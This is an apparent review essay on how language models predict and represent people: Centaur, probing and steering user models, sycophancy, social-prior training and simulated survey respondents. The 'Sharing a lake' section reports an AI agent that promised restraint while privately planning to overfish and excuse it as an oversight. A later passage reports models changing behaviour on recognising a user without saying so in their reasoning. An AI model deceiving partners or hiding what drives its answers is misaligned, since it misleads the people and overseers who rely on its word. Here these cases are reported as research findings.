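A more direct remedy is to train a language model on what people did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote each experiment out as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses and called the result Centaur. They kept the original network fixed and trained only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. The training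 counted only errors on people's responses, so the model did not learn to reproduce the instructions.

They tested Centaur on participants it had not seen, then on experiments it had not seen. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to people's actual responses, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
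|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 0.19 | 0.15 | – |

Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment. Its advantage over Llama was smaller on logical reasoning, but that test was the most demanding because the training data included no logic problems.

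News reports gave a different figure. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports a claim of "up to 64% accuracy" across a series of experiments. In the paper, that number comes from one study in which participants guessed another player's moves in economic games. Centaur took the participant's place and guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time when the other player was human, and 35 per cent when it was an artificial agent. People in the original study also found the artificial agent harder to predict.

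Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Critics object that predicting responses does not explain them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a path to a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", since it proposes no mechanism and could in principle fit data that has nothing to do with thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that does not would look equivalent if researchers compared only their outputs. Others doubt that Centaur's outputs are human enough, and O'Grady (2025) reports the complaint that it can recall far more digits than a person and react at superhuman speed.

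*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises another worry, that Centaur may have learned regularities in the answers and made little use of the tasks. For example, if participants tend to repeat their last choice, a model can predict many responses from the previous ones without using the instructions. The test with a new story cannot rule this out, because the underlying task was the same and the regularities would still hold.

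Binz and colleagues have some evidence that Centaur does more than repeat the last choice. They let it play whole experiments by itself, so the only earlier choices it saw were its own. In one task, it scored an average of 54.1, close to people's 52.8, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. In another, its simulated players varied in roughly the way people do. A model that only repeated the last choice would probably fail these tests, but they covered just three kinds of experiment, all in the training data or closely related to it.

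The missing explanation may not matter if the goal is only prediction. Musslick (2025) compares a simulated participant to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. The predictions then need to hold up elsewhere, and the results are mixed. On the 20 datasets in *SimBench*, Centaur scored 8.5, while a version of the same Llama model with ordinary chatbot training scored 16.6. Centaur was better at preserving disagreement among people, and the chatbot version did better where most people agreed.

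## What chatbots assume their users want

Centaur and the models in *SimBench* predict what groups of people will do, but a chatbot has to answer one person at a time. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she skipped her sister's birthday dinner and that her sister has stopped speaking to her. She asks whether she was wrong. She may want an honest opinion or reassurance, and the right reply depends on which. The chatbot's user model may include a guess about what she wants, but that guess isn't labeled inside the network, so researchers first need a way to find it.

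### Reading a user model and changing it

As a chatbot processes a message, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates one fact, such as the user's age, from these numbers:

estimate = v · h + b

Here h is the list of activations and v is a list of weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. Researchers choose v and b by fitting the formula to conversations for which they already know the answer.

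The weights also define a direction, which researchers can use to steer the chatbot. While it writes its reply, they add a multiple of the weights to its activations:

new h = h + α × v

Suppose there are only two activations, 0.5 and 2, with weights of 0.6 and 0.1 and a constant of 0.1. The probe's estimate is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Steering with α at −1 subtracts the weights from the activations, which changes them to −0.1 and 1.9 and lowers the estimate to 0.23. This subtraction always lowers the estimate, so we learn more by checking whether the chatbot's reply changes too. If it doesn't, the probe may be reading something that the chatbot never uses.

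*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that shows an open model's guesses about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during the conversation. The user can change a guess and see how the answers change. In one example, changing the guess about socioeconomic status changed the model's advice about flights to Hawaii. The guesses also update after each message. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, "Hi, how are you?" might shift the age guess from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might shift it to older adult.

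After six turns of conversation, the chatbot's guesses about its users were right about 78 per cent of the time, though less often for women. People who tried the dashboard used it to find biased answers and felt more in control of the chatbot.

It is less clear that the probes read a model of the *user*. In the slides for a talk, Viegas (2024), who worked on the dashboard, asks whether they capture attributes of the person or only of the person's words. When someone writes that they own a Rolls-Royce, the probe predicts that they are wealthy, but it might be responding only to the name of an expensive car. Steering doesn't fully settle this, since strengthening a general association with luxury could also change the flights a chatbot recommends. A sentence such as "My boss owns a Rolls-Royce" would be a better test, because it mentions the same car but is weak evidence of the user's own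 wealth.

A direction that is good for reading a chatbot's guess about its user may be poor for changing it. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for reading and for control. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared two ways of finding a direction in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. One fits the boundary that best separates examples with a property from those without it, and the other subtracts the average activations of the two groups. For deception and high-stakes conversations, the fitted boundary was better at detection and the difference in averages was better at steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of honesty. A developer who wants to display a guess and let users correct it therefore needs to test a direction for both reading and steering.

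### Asking models to state their assumptions

The chatbot could not learn from the woman's age and education whether she wants honesty or comfort. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots' guesses about what users want in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, and suggest that many sycophantic replies come from wrong guesses. They asked language models to describe the three most likely "mental models" of a user, with a probability for each, before replying. For the main comparison, they used 500 messages from each of six datasets.

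| Dataset | Contents | Assumptions containing the word "validation" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OEQ | Requests for personal advice | 26 |
| AITA | Reddit posts asking "Am I the asshole?", by people who were in the wrong | 25 |
| IR | Messages about conflicts with other people | 27 |
| Cancer-Myth | Questions based on false beliefs about cancer | 7 |
| Factual | Trivia questions, some with a suggested answer | 8 |
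| WildChat | Ordinary chatbot conversations | 2 |

"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers on all three personal datasets. On the Reddit posts, it appeared in more than a quarter of the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers also asked for scores from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions. They expected six of these to increase sycophancy: that the user wants validation, emotional support, companionship or a sense of belonging, that the user is right, and that the user knows more about the situation than the model does. They expected the other three to reduce it: that the user wants information, practical help or an objective view.

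A language model then rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of social sycophancy: validation (comforting the user and endorsing their feelings), indirectness (making vague suggestions instead of clear statements), and framing (accepting a questionable premise). Replies were more validating when the chatbot assumed the user wanted emotional support (a correlation of 0.62), and they accepted the premise more readily when it assumed the user was right (0.47). GPT-4o scored highest on the assumptions expected to increase sycophancy. Gemini scored highest on those expected to reduce sycophancy, and earlier work had found it the least socially sycophantic.

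These correlations could come from the messages themselves. A distressed message might lead a model both to report that the user wants support and to write a comforting reply, even if the assumption had no effect on the reply. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the nine scores from the activations of two Llama models, then steered the models along the resulting directions.

Most of the results fit their hypothesis. Strengthening the assumptions in the first group made replies more validating and more indirect. Strengthening the assumptions that users want information or practical help generally made replies less validating and less likely to accept the user's premise, though the effect on premises was small. Many of the reported correlations are close to 1, but they measure only how consistently the score rose or fell as the steering got stronger, not how much it changed.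 Results for individual assumptions were more mixed. Steering towards "the user is right" made replies more validating with some probes and less so with others.

Steering a model to assume that the user wanted objectivity made its replies more indirect, which clearly contradicted the hypothesis. It also made the model more likely to go along with wrong answers to trivia questions and less likely to correct false beliefs about cancer, though the effects of steering on those two datasets were weak. The researchers suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct. If so, a chatbot that assumes the woman wants an objective view might describe her side and her sister's side at length without saying whether she was wrong.

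Steering the assumptions reduced answer quality less than steering sycophancy directly. When the researchers steered with directions from probes trained on sycophancy ratings, an automatic measure of answer quality fell by more than half in the worst case, compared with about 10 per cent for the assumptions. They interpret this as a sign that assumptions are a step on the way to sycophantic behaviour.

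That is plausible, but it is unclear what the probes detected. Many were trained to predict scores from GPT-4o or Gemini using a Llama model's activations. They may therefore have picked up features that any careful reader would notice in a message, such as anxious wording, whether or not Llama treats them as facts about the user. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may capture correlated features of language. When they steered the larger Llama model and then asked for its assumptions, its answers clearly shifted as expected for only 17 of the 27 probes.

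### What people expect from a person and from an AI

Human readers often make similar guesses. For 90 of the messages, three people each scored the same nine assumptions. The largest models ranked high-scoring messages above low-scoring ones about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. People also rated GPT-4o's descriptions of users 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy. But these judges had not written the messages, so agreement with them doesn't show that the models knew what the writers wanted.

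Cheng and colleagues argue that the models err by treating a question to an AI like a question to a friend. They showed people a set of questions. Some participants said what kind of support the asker was seeking, while others imagined asking an AI the question and said what support they would expect. The table gives the percentage of answers that were reassurance or comfort rather than information.

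| Questions | Asker in general | Asking an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written to hint at a wish for reassurance | 94 | 58 |
| Reddit posts | 68 | 54 |

The models' scores for validation-seeking averaged above 0.72 on both sets, which the researchers take as a sign that models follow the norms of human conversation.

However, the two groups answered slightly different questions. The woman could want comfort from a chatbot without expecting to get it, and Cheng and colleagues note that expectations may differ from preferences. A follow-up with more closely matched wording supports part of their conclusion. Two groups read the same text, one as a "user message to an AI" and the other as a "message", and the first group thought the writer wanted more information and practical help than the second group did.

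Even when people imagined asking an AI, more than half expected reassurance or comfort. A chatbot that assumed its users wanted this would be right slightly more often than wrong on these questions. But a chatbot can be sycophantic even when it is right about what the user wants. The people who wrote the Reddit posts had behaved badly, and telling them otherwise would be sycophantic even if they hoped to hear it. A better user model would help a chatbot respond to the woman who wants an honest opinion, but it would also need a reason to be honest with the one who wants to hear she did nothing wrong.

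### Training models on different accounts of their users

Cheng and colleagues attribute the assumptions to training on conversations between people, but they did not test this by changing the training. In a related experiment, described in *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed the text a model was given about AI users and measured how it then treated people. They call a model's general expectations about its users a social prior, because they are the starting point for interpreting each new person.

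The researchers collected 1,625 realistic uses of AI, such as a scientist asking for a literature review. For each training document, a language model wrote four matching versions with the same task, setting and genre but a different motive:

- Prosocial users want to help others, for example by making research findings easier to use.
- Self-advancing users pursue their own careers by legitimate means.
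- Task-focused users just want to finish the review.
- Antisocial users exploit others, for example by leaving out contrary evidence to mislead funders.

The researchers trained separate copies of the open model Qwen3-32B, each on about 12,000 documents presenting one of four accounts of users' motives. They repeated the training three times for each motive. Every copy came to endorse the account in its own documents. The researchers had also fitted a truth probe to the original model using unrelated statements, and it scored that account as more true than the other three.

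The antisocial copy attributed bad intent to 78 per cent of requests that other researchers had written to be harmless, compared with at most 2 per cent for the original model and the other copies. Even so, it gave more help than the original model with malicious requests, with an average assistance score of 0.27 compared with 0.03, and less help with harmless ones.

The researchers also used a trust game. The model starts with $10 and can send some of it to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player decides how much to return. If the model sends $4, the other player receives $12. If they return $5, the model ends up with $11 and the other player with $7.

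In one test, the model saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned very little. In another, the same record came from a random device that decided how much to return, though the other player still kept the rest. The table shows the average amounts models sent and the results of a replication on another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B.

| Same exploitative record | Qwen, prosocial | Qwen, antisocial | OLMo, prosocial | OLMo, antisocial |
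|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | $4.30 | $0.08 | – | $1.50 |
| Sent to a random device | $5.40 | $7.19 | $6.50 | $3.50 |

The antisocial Qwen copy therefore seems to have treated a poor record as a reason for distrust only when a person had chosen the returns, which a general reluctance to send money would not explain. Even after ten generous exchanges, it sent $7.30 to someone described simply as a person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants, the group that its training documents had portrayed as exploiters.

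Some of the results are harder to explain as changes in trust. After three exploitative exchanges, the prosocial copy also sent nothing, but after ten it sent $4.30. With no record of earlier exchanges, both Qwen copies sent more than the original model, even though the antisocial copy reported less trust on a questionnaire.

The OLMo results confirm the general pattern but not all of the details. The prosocial copy sent an unfamiliar person $3.40, the original model sent $2.30, and the antisocial copy sent $1.10. However, the antisocial copy expected slightly more money back than the prosocial one, so its forecasts don't explain its lower payments. The antisocial OLMo copy also sent more to the device than to a person, but it sent the device less than the prosocial copy did, whereas the antisocial Qwen copy sent the device more than its prosocial counterpart.

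### Sharing a lake with other agents

To study cooperation, Kumar and colleagues had five AI agents fish in a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents choose their catches in private and then discuss the results. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons are left and the lake fills up again.

Five agents based on the original Qwen model kept fish in the lake for all 12 months in every run. With one agent replaced by a prosocial copy, 14 of 15 groups still lasted the full year. With an antisocial copy instead, no group did, and the fish lasted 3.7 months on average.

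In one run, the antisocial agent took 30 tons in the first month while the others took 10 each. That left 30 tons, which grew to 60. If all five had then caught 10 tons each, only 10 would have remained. The agent promised to take no more than 10 tons but privately planned to take 12, because it could pass off the difference as an oversight. It offered a similar excuse the next month, and the lake collapsed in the fourth. In all 15 runs, the antisocial agent planned to mislead the others in its first month. It exceeded the promised amount in 82 per cent of the months that followed a promise.

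Expecting others to cheat could explain why the antisocial agent rushed to catch fish before they did, but it doesn't so easily explain the excuses it carefully prepared to give agents that were keeping to the limit. The agent was behaving like the users in its training documents, and the copies trained on those documents also scored higher on tests of manipulativeness and narcissism. Under Anthropic's persona selection account, training could have strengthened a character who exploits people as well as a picture of users who exploit people. Kumar and colleagues found that adjusting the directions linked to such characters made little difference to beliefs or payments in the trust game, though they say this does not rule out the explanation.

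The experiments ruled out some simpler causes. Documents about people suffering misfortunes did not have the same effect, so gloomy text alone was not enough. Most of the effect remained after removing descriptions of how AI assistants behave. A separate copy trained on texts about misaligned AI also destroyed the lake in most runs, but it rarely planned to deceive the others and mostly did not endorse the cynical account of users.

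The prosocial training also had a downside: when all five agents were prosocial copies, only 6 of 15 groups lasted the year. In the OLMo version, groups of the original model could not reliably sustain the lake, so the damage from one bad agent was harder to measure, though the trend was similar.

When antisocial documents made up only 1 per cent of the text in this extra training and ordinary web text made up the rest, the models endorsed the antisocial account of users 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after web text alone. The proportion of antisocial documents affected behaviour differently. At 1 per cent, the models still sent an unfamiliar person $4.38, compared with $3.51 when every document was antisocial. These results come from a short period of training at the end of a model's development, and it is unclear whether news reports about fraud would have the same influence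 if they made up 1 per cent of the far larger mixture of text that a model learns from first.

### A suspicious model that flatters less

Kumar and colleagues used Cheng's methods to ask their models about the users making 300 requests for advice. The antisocial copy assumed that users were seeking more validation and less objectivity than the other models assumed. Yet it had the lowest scores of any model for validation, indirectness and framing, which suggests that assuming users want validation isn't enough to cause sycophancy. The antisocial OLMo copy also scored lowest on validation and framing.

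The models' descriptions of users suggest a reason. In one request, a user asked whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described a person who felt unappreciated and wanted more balance in the relationship. The antisocial copy described someone using the negotiation for "emotional leverage" and trying to punish the husband by making him pay more. Ideas such as manipulation and coercion appeared in 36 per cent of its descriptions, compared with 8 per cent or less for the other models. A model may have little reason to comfort someone it describes this way, even if it also assumes they want comfort.

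The two studies are compatible if a model's belief about the user affects its behaviour only in combination with its other beliefs and its own aims, just as goals and beliefs predict an action only when combined with a planner. Cheng and colleagues adjusted one assumption at a time in models that were otherwise disposed to please people, and sycophancy generally changed with it. Kumar and colleagues changed the models' whole attitude to users. Their results show that a model can assume users want validation without being sycophantic. The results don't rule out an effect of that assumption, because the antisocial copy differed from the others in many ways.

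Steering the antisocial copy's assumption that users seek validation would be a more direct test. If strengthening the assumption still made the replies more comforting, it would affect that copy's replies too, but suspicion would be making them less comforting overall. If strengthening it made the replies colder, Cheng's explanation would apply only to models that are trying to please.

The disagreement also matters for testing chatbots, because developers who measured only sycophancy would rank the antisocial copy best among these models, even though it wrongly suspected most people with harmless requests and gave more help with malicious ones. Praising the woman's decision to skip the dinner and accusing her of trying to hurt her sister are both mistakes, but only the praise would raise a sycophancy score.

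### How accurately assistants infer who is asking

A chatbot's guesses about its users are hard to check for accuracy because it rarely states them. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) infers them from the model's answers to indirect questions. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has apparently assumed that the user lives in Japan. The researchers call such an assumption a revealed belief. They also trained a second language model, a decoder, to answer questions about users using the first model's activations.

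On real conversations, the decoder identified users' gender correctly 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the model was asked directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, in 73 per cent of cases, as it should, because a decoder of the user model is meant to recover the model's guess even when that guess is wrong.

The researchers also wrote easier test cases, in which a fictional user describes themselves in stereotypical terms without stating their gender, country, occupation or religion. Even on these, the revealed beliefs of two Llama models matched the intended answer only about two thirds of the time, though three of the four attributes had more than 60 possible values.

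Some of a chatbot's apparent inferences about its user are only defaults. When a user asked the Llama models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. The models also tended to assume that users were American. These defaults were so strong in the real conversations that Choi and colleagues could measure revealed beliefs only for gender, and only in the smaller model.

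Newer commercial models also represent their users. Anthropic trained pairs of networks on the activations of three Claude models, the most recent being Opus 4.6. One network describes the activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct them from the description. The descriptions can reveal a user's traits, such as gender. However, the training rewards descriptions that help the reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithfulness.

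Deployed assistants often receive more direct evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, includes a logged-in user's email address in the model's input. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) told Claude models that they were working for 280 different people, some famous and some invented. When given the user's name and profession and asked what it knew about them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named specific achievements for 61 to 71 per cent of the famous people.

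Recognising a user slightly changed how the models behaved on tasks unrelated to the user's identity. With well-known AI researchers, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would. The differences between individuals were larger. Compared with ordinary users, the model expressed suspicion 7.3 percentage points less often when borderline requests appeared to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more often when they appeared to come from the linguist Emily Bender.

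Most of 24 models from six families also reported less confidence when the user was Askell. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 3 per cent of their reasoning traces, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30 per cent. A developer who reads these traces would miss most of the effect. Cheng's method of asking models for their assumptions might reveal more, but their answers may not describe what influenced their earlier replies.

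### Revising a wrong first guess

The dashboard's guesses changed with each message, so a first impression does not necessarily fix a user model. An experiment by Kamdar (2025) suggests how an early clue continues to matter. Even after several turns about something else, probes could identify what a user believed with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.9 per cent for a method based on word frequencies. When Kamdar blocked the network's access to the words that had revealed the belief, accuracy fell almost to chance. The network seems to have retrieved the belief from the earlier text instead of carrying it forward. If so, it could retrieve both a user's correction and the misleading remark that caused the wrong guess.

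The strength of the first guess also matters. Kumar and colleagues tested requests that could serve good or bad purposes, placing five earlier requests from the same fictional user before each one. The earlier requests suggested either that the user was considerate or that the user exploited people. The exploitative history raised the probability of bad intent by 26 to 29 percentage points in the other trained copies, but made no difference to the antisocial copy, which already inferred bad intent in 99 per cent of such requests.

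Bayes' rule could explain most of this. The antisocial copy may be weighing the evidence reasonably but starting from such an extreme assumption that five considerate requests barely lower its estimate of bad intent. Suppose each history is twice as likely to come from one kind of user as from the other. A model that starts with a 23 per cent probability of bad intent, the highest figure for any of the other models, should move to 37 per cent after the exploitative history and to 13 per cent after the considerate one. A model that starts at 99 per cent should move only to 99.5 or 98 per cent.

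Long conversations can also strengthen the assumptions that Cheng and colleagues linked to sycophancy. They examined eight real transcripts, each with more than 500 turns, from six people who had suffered serious psychological harm as chatbots reinforced their delusions. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini increasingly assumed that the users wanted things like emotional support and companionship. Llama's scores for these assumptions fell, possibly because it handles long texts less well. The users may have become more dependent, so the rising scores don't prove that the models were failing to correct a mistake. But in simulated conversations, some of these assumptions grew faster when the transcript included the model's own earlier guesses, which suggests that a guess can reinforce itself.

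Users can correct a chatbot, though this often fails. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, users initially try to fix a misunderstanding in about 10 per cent of cases, rising to 30 per cent after one attempt and over 50 per cent after two. Users also clarify what the assistant meant about three times as often as the assistant clarifies what they meant. In about one session in ten, they give up and start again. Restarting erases the chatbot's wrong guess, unless the chatbot has saved it to memory, but also erases anything useful it had learned about them.

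## Simulated survey respondents and caricature

When researchers have a language model answer a survey in a person's place, she has no chance to correct it if it misjudges her, as a chatbot user could try to do. Simulated respondents are attractive because they are cheap, do not get tired and can be asked questions that might distress real people. But if the model has little information about a person, its answers may caricature her group.

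### What the model learns about the person

Suppose a county wants to know whether residents would pay a higher tax for more buses. One resident is a 45-year-old Republican in a rural area who works nights at a care home.

The simplest way to simulate her is with a demographic label. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which lists attributes such as age, party, religion and income and instructs the model to answer as this specific person would. The label doesn't include her goals, beliefs or constraints, so the model has to infer them from what it has learned about people with similar labels. It will probably predict that she opposes the tax. The prompt also instructs the model not to "hedge or speak in generalities", although a label alone supports little more than generalities. If the person has answered earlier questions, the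 prompt includes those answers too.

In a life-history interview, she might mention that her shift ends before the first bus leaves and that she would happily sell her car. The model then has a constraint and a goal in her own words, but it must still infer how they affect her view of the tax.

A record of past answers is more systematic. It might show that she distrusts local government, which is a belief, or that she turns down risky bets, which is evidence of what she values. Scores on reasoning tests can indicate the limits of her planning. But the record covers only the questions she was asked, so it may contain nothing about buses. Researchers often call a simulation built on this much data about one real person a digital twin.

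With all three methods, the agent model itself remains implicit in the network.

### Two tests for caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents a method for measuring caricature, which it defines as a portrayal that exaggerates the features that set its subject apart. The method therefore checks whether a simulation differs from a default one, and then whether it exaggerates those features.

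In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote 100 comments for each combination of a persona and a topic. When the topic was computers and electronics, the comments it wrote as "a person" were about that topic, but those it wrote as a nonbinary person focused on identity and LGBTQ+ activism.

To test for a difference, the researchers trained a classifier on 80 per cent of these two sets of comments and measured how often it correctly sorted the rest. A score of 50 per cent is no better than guessing and means the simulation can't be a caricature. A high score doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, since some groups do hold different opinions.

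The test for exaggeration uses two defaults: comments on the topic by "a person", and comments by the persona on no particular topic. The researchers found the words that distinguish these two sets and converted each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. They then calculated a direction that points from the topic towards the persona:

V = average embedding of persona words − average embedding of topic words

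Cosine similarity measures how closely a comment's embedding lines up with V, from −1 (the opposite direction) to 1 (the same direction). The exaggeration score is

(c − c_topic) / (c_persona − c_topic)

where c is the average similarity for the comments being tested, c_topic is the average for "a person" writing on the topic, and c_persona is the average for the persona writing on no topic.

Suppose c_topic is −0.3 and c_persona is 0.5. If the nonbinary persona's comments on computers average 0.3, their score is (0.3 + 0.3)/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.75. This places them three quarters of the way from c_topic to c_persona, the value for what GPT-4 writes as this persona when the prompt doesn't mention computers. Comments that mentioned the writer's identity once and then discussed laptops might average −0.2, for a score of about 0.13.

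Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas in two formats, an online forum and an interview. The classifier could distinguish every persona's comments from the default. In the forum, the exaggeration scores were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. The highest-scoring personas in the interview were the same, except that the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona. The man and woman personas had the lowest scores.

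General, uncontroversial topics led to the most caricature. Health scored highest, followed by philosophy and religion. When the researchers made the health topics more specific in five stages, the caricature scores fell steadily, presumably because a specific question gives the model something to write about besides the label.

A caricature is different from a stereotype, which is a generalisation about a group, such as the idea that women do the housework. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no set topic, one of its comments praised her new vacuum cleaner. The simulated women's comments contained other gender stereotypes, but their caricature scores were low because they mostly stayed on topic. A caricature can also reduce everyone in a group to one interest without using negative stereotypes.

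The main weakness of these tests is that they compare GPT-4's writing only with more of GPT-4's writing. Without comments from real people, we can't tell from a low score whether women would write such comments, or from a high score how often nonbinary people bring up their identity when they discuss computers.

### Comparing simulations with members of the group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared language models' answers with people's in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 participants across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and collected 100 written answers per group from people and from each of four models, including GPT-4. Some participants answered as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

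The researchers suspected that models would resemble the imitators because people rarely identify themselves when they write online, so text that names a group may well come from an outsider. They used six measures of similarity, such as whether the human answer closest to each model answer came from a member or an imitator. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the models were significantly closer to the imitators, counting each pairing of a measure and a model as one comparison.

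| Persona | "What is it like to be…" (out of 24) | Political opinions (out of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 | 32 |

When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. This has little to do with immigration policy, though a sighted person might imagine that it matters. The problem did not appear when the models judged whether messages were toxic, and the personas made little difference on that task.

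The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. After the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-4's 100 answers to a question typically covered only three. GPT-4 repeatedly wrote about people ignoring nonbinary people's pronouns, whereas nonbinary participants described more varied experiences, including using both "he" and "they".

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the standard training objective, which rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the text that comes next. This probably isn't the full explanation. If 70 per cent of people answer yes, a model does best on that objective by giving "yes" a probability of 70 per cent, and random samples from it would then vary as much as people's answers do. Later training, which favours the kinds of answers that developers want, is a likelier cause, and the researchers suspect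 it made the GPT models especially flat. But training models to be polite can't be the only cause, because a model whose developers had removed moralising examples was also less varied than people.

They tried three remedies:

- Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often made the answers more like those of Black participants, though not with every model. It helped less with names typical of White people.
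- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, did not solve the flattening. GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers varied as much as people's in meaning.
- When the aim was only to collect varied ideas, personas based on hobbies, personality types or even star signs worked at least as well as demographic ones.

### How an average can be right when the spread is wrong

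A model can reproduce a group's average answer but miss the disagreement within the group. If half the group answers 2 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 6, a model that answers 4 for everyone gets the average exactly right but removes all the disagreement.

Simulated answers can vary less than real ones even when a model makes the best possible guess for each person. If a description explains a share s of the variance in people's answers, the standard deviation of the best numerical guesses is √s times that of the real answers. For example, if the description explains a quarter of the variance, the guesses are half as spread out as the answers.

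On yes-or-no questions, predicting each person's answer as accurately as possible conflicts with reproducing the group's distribution of answers. Suppose 70 per cent of a county's Democrats and 40 per cent of its Republicans support a bus tax. A model given only a person's party will be right most often if it answers yes for every Democrat and no for every Republican. It then matches 70 per cent of the Democrats, but turns a 30-point gap between the parties into a 100-point one. If it instead answers yes for a random 70 per cent of Democrats, it reproduces their average and spread but matches only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of them.

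This could partly explain a finding from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look almost universal. More information about each person should reduce the conflict, because it lets the model identify which Republicans support the tax.

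### Accuracy for individuals

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised in 2026 to use Claude Opus 5.5) provides the strongest evidence that richer information helps. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, starting with their life story and asking follow-up questions. The participants also completed surveys, a personality test, five economic games for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. This showed how consistent they were.

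The table shows how often each simulation's answer matched the real person's on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances.

| Information given to Claude Opus 5.5 | Same answer as the person (%) |
|---|---|
| Demographic label | 60.4 |
| Short self-description | 59.7 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
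| *Comparison: most common answer for everyone* | 59.3 |
| *Comparison: the same person two weeks later* | 79.5 |

Using a label was therefore barely better than giving everyone the most popular answer. Using the interview and survey together closed almost two thirds of the gap between the label's accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers. The interviews directly answered about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A random fifth of the interview was nearly as useful as the whole, with an accuracy of 67.1 per cent.

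Training also helped, but only with detailed information. A smaller open model reached 75.2 per cent after Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. The same training with only demographic labels gave 62.2 per cent.

None of this improved predictions of what people did with money. In games about sharing, trust and cooperation, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.27 with a label and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The researchers suggest that people describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The extra information also didn't correct the tendency to predict overly rational choices in these games.

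Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then compared 1,784 of these people with their own twins in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects from privacy to luxury goods.

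The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the difference between the twin's and the person's answers by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. On a seven-point scale, where the range is 6, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's across participants.

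| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 past answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic label | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| *Comparison: random answers* | 0.629 | 0.001 |

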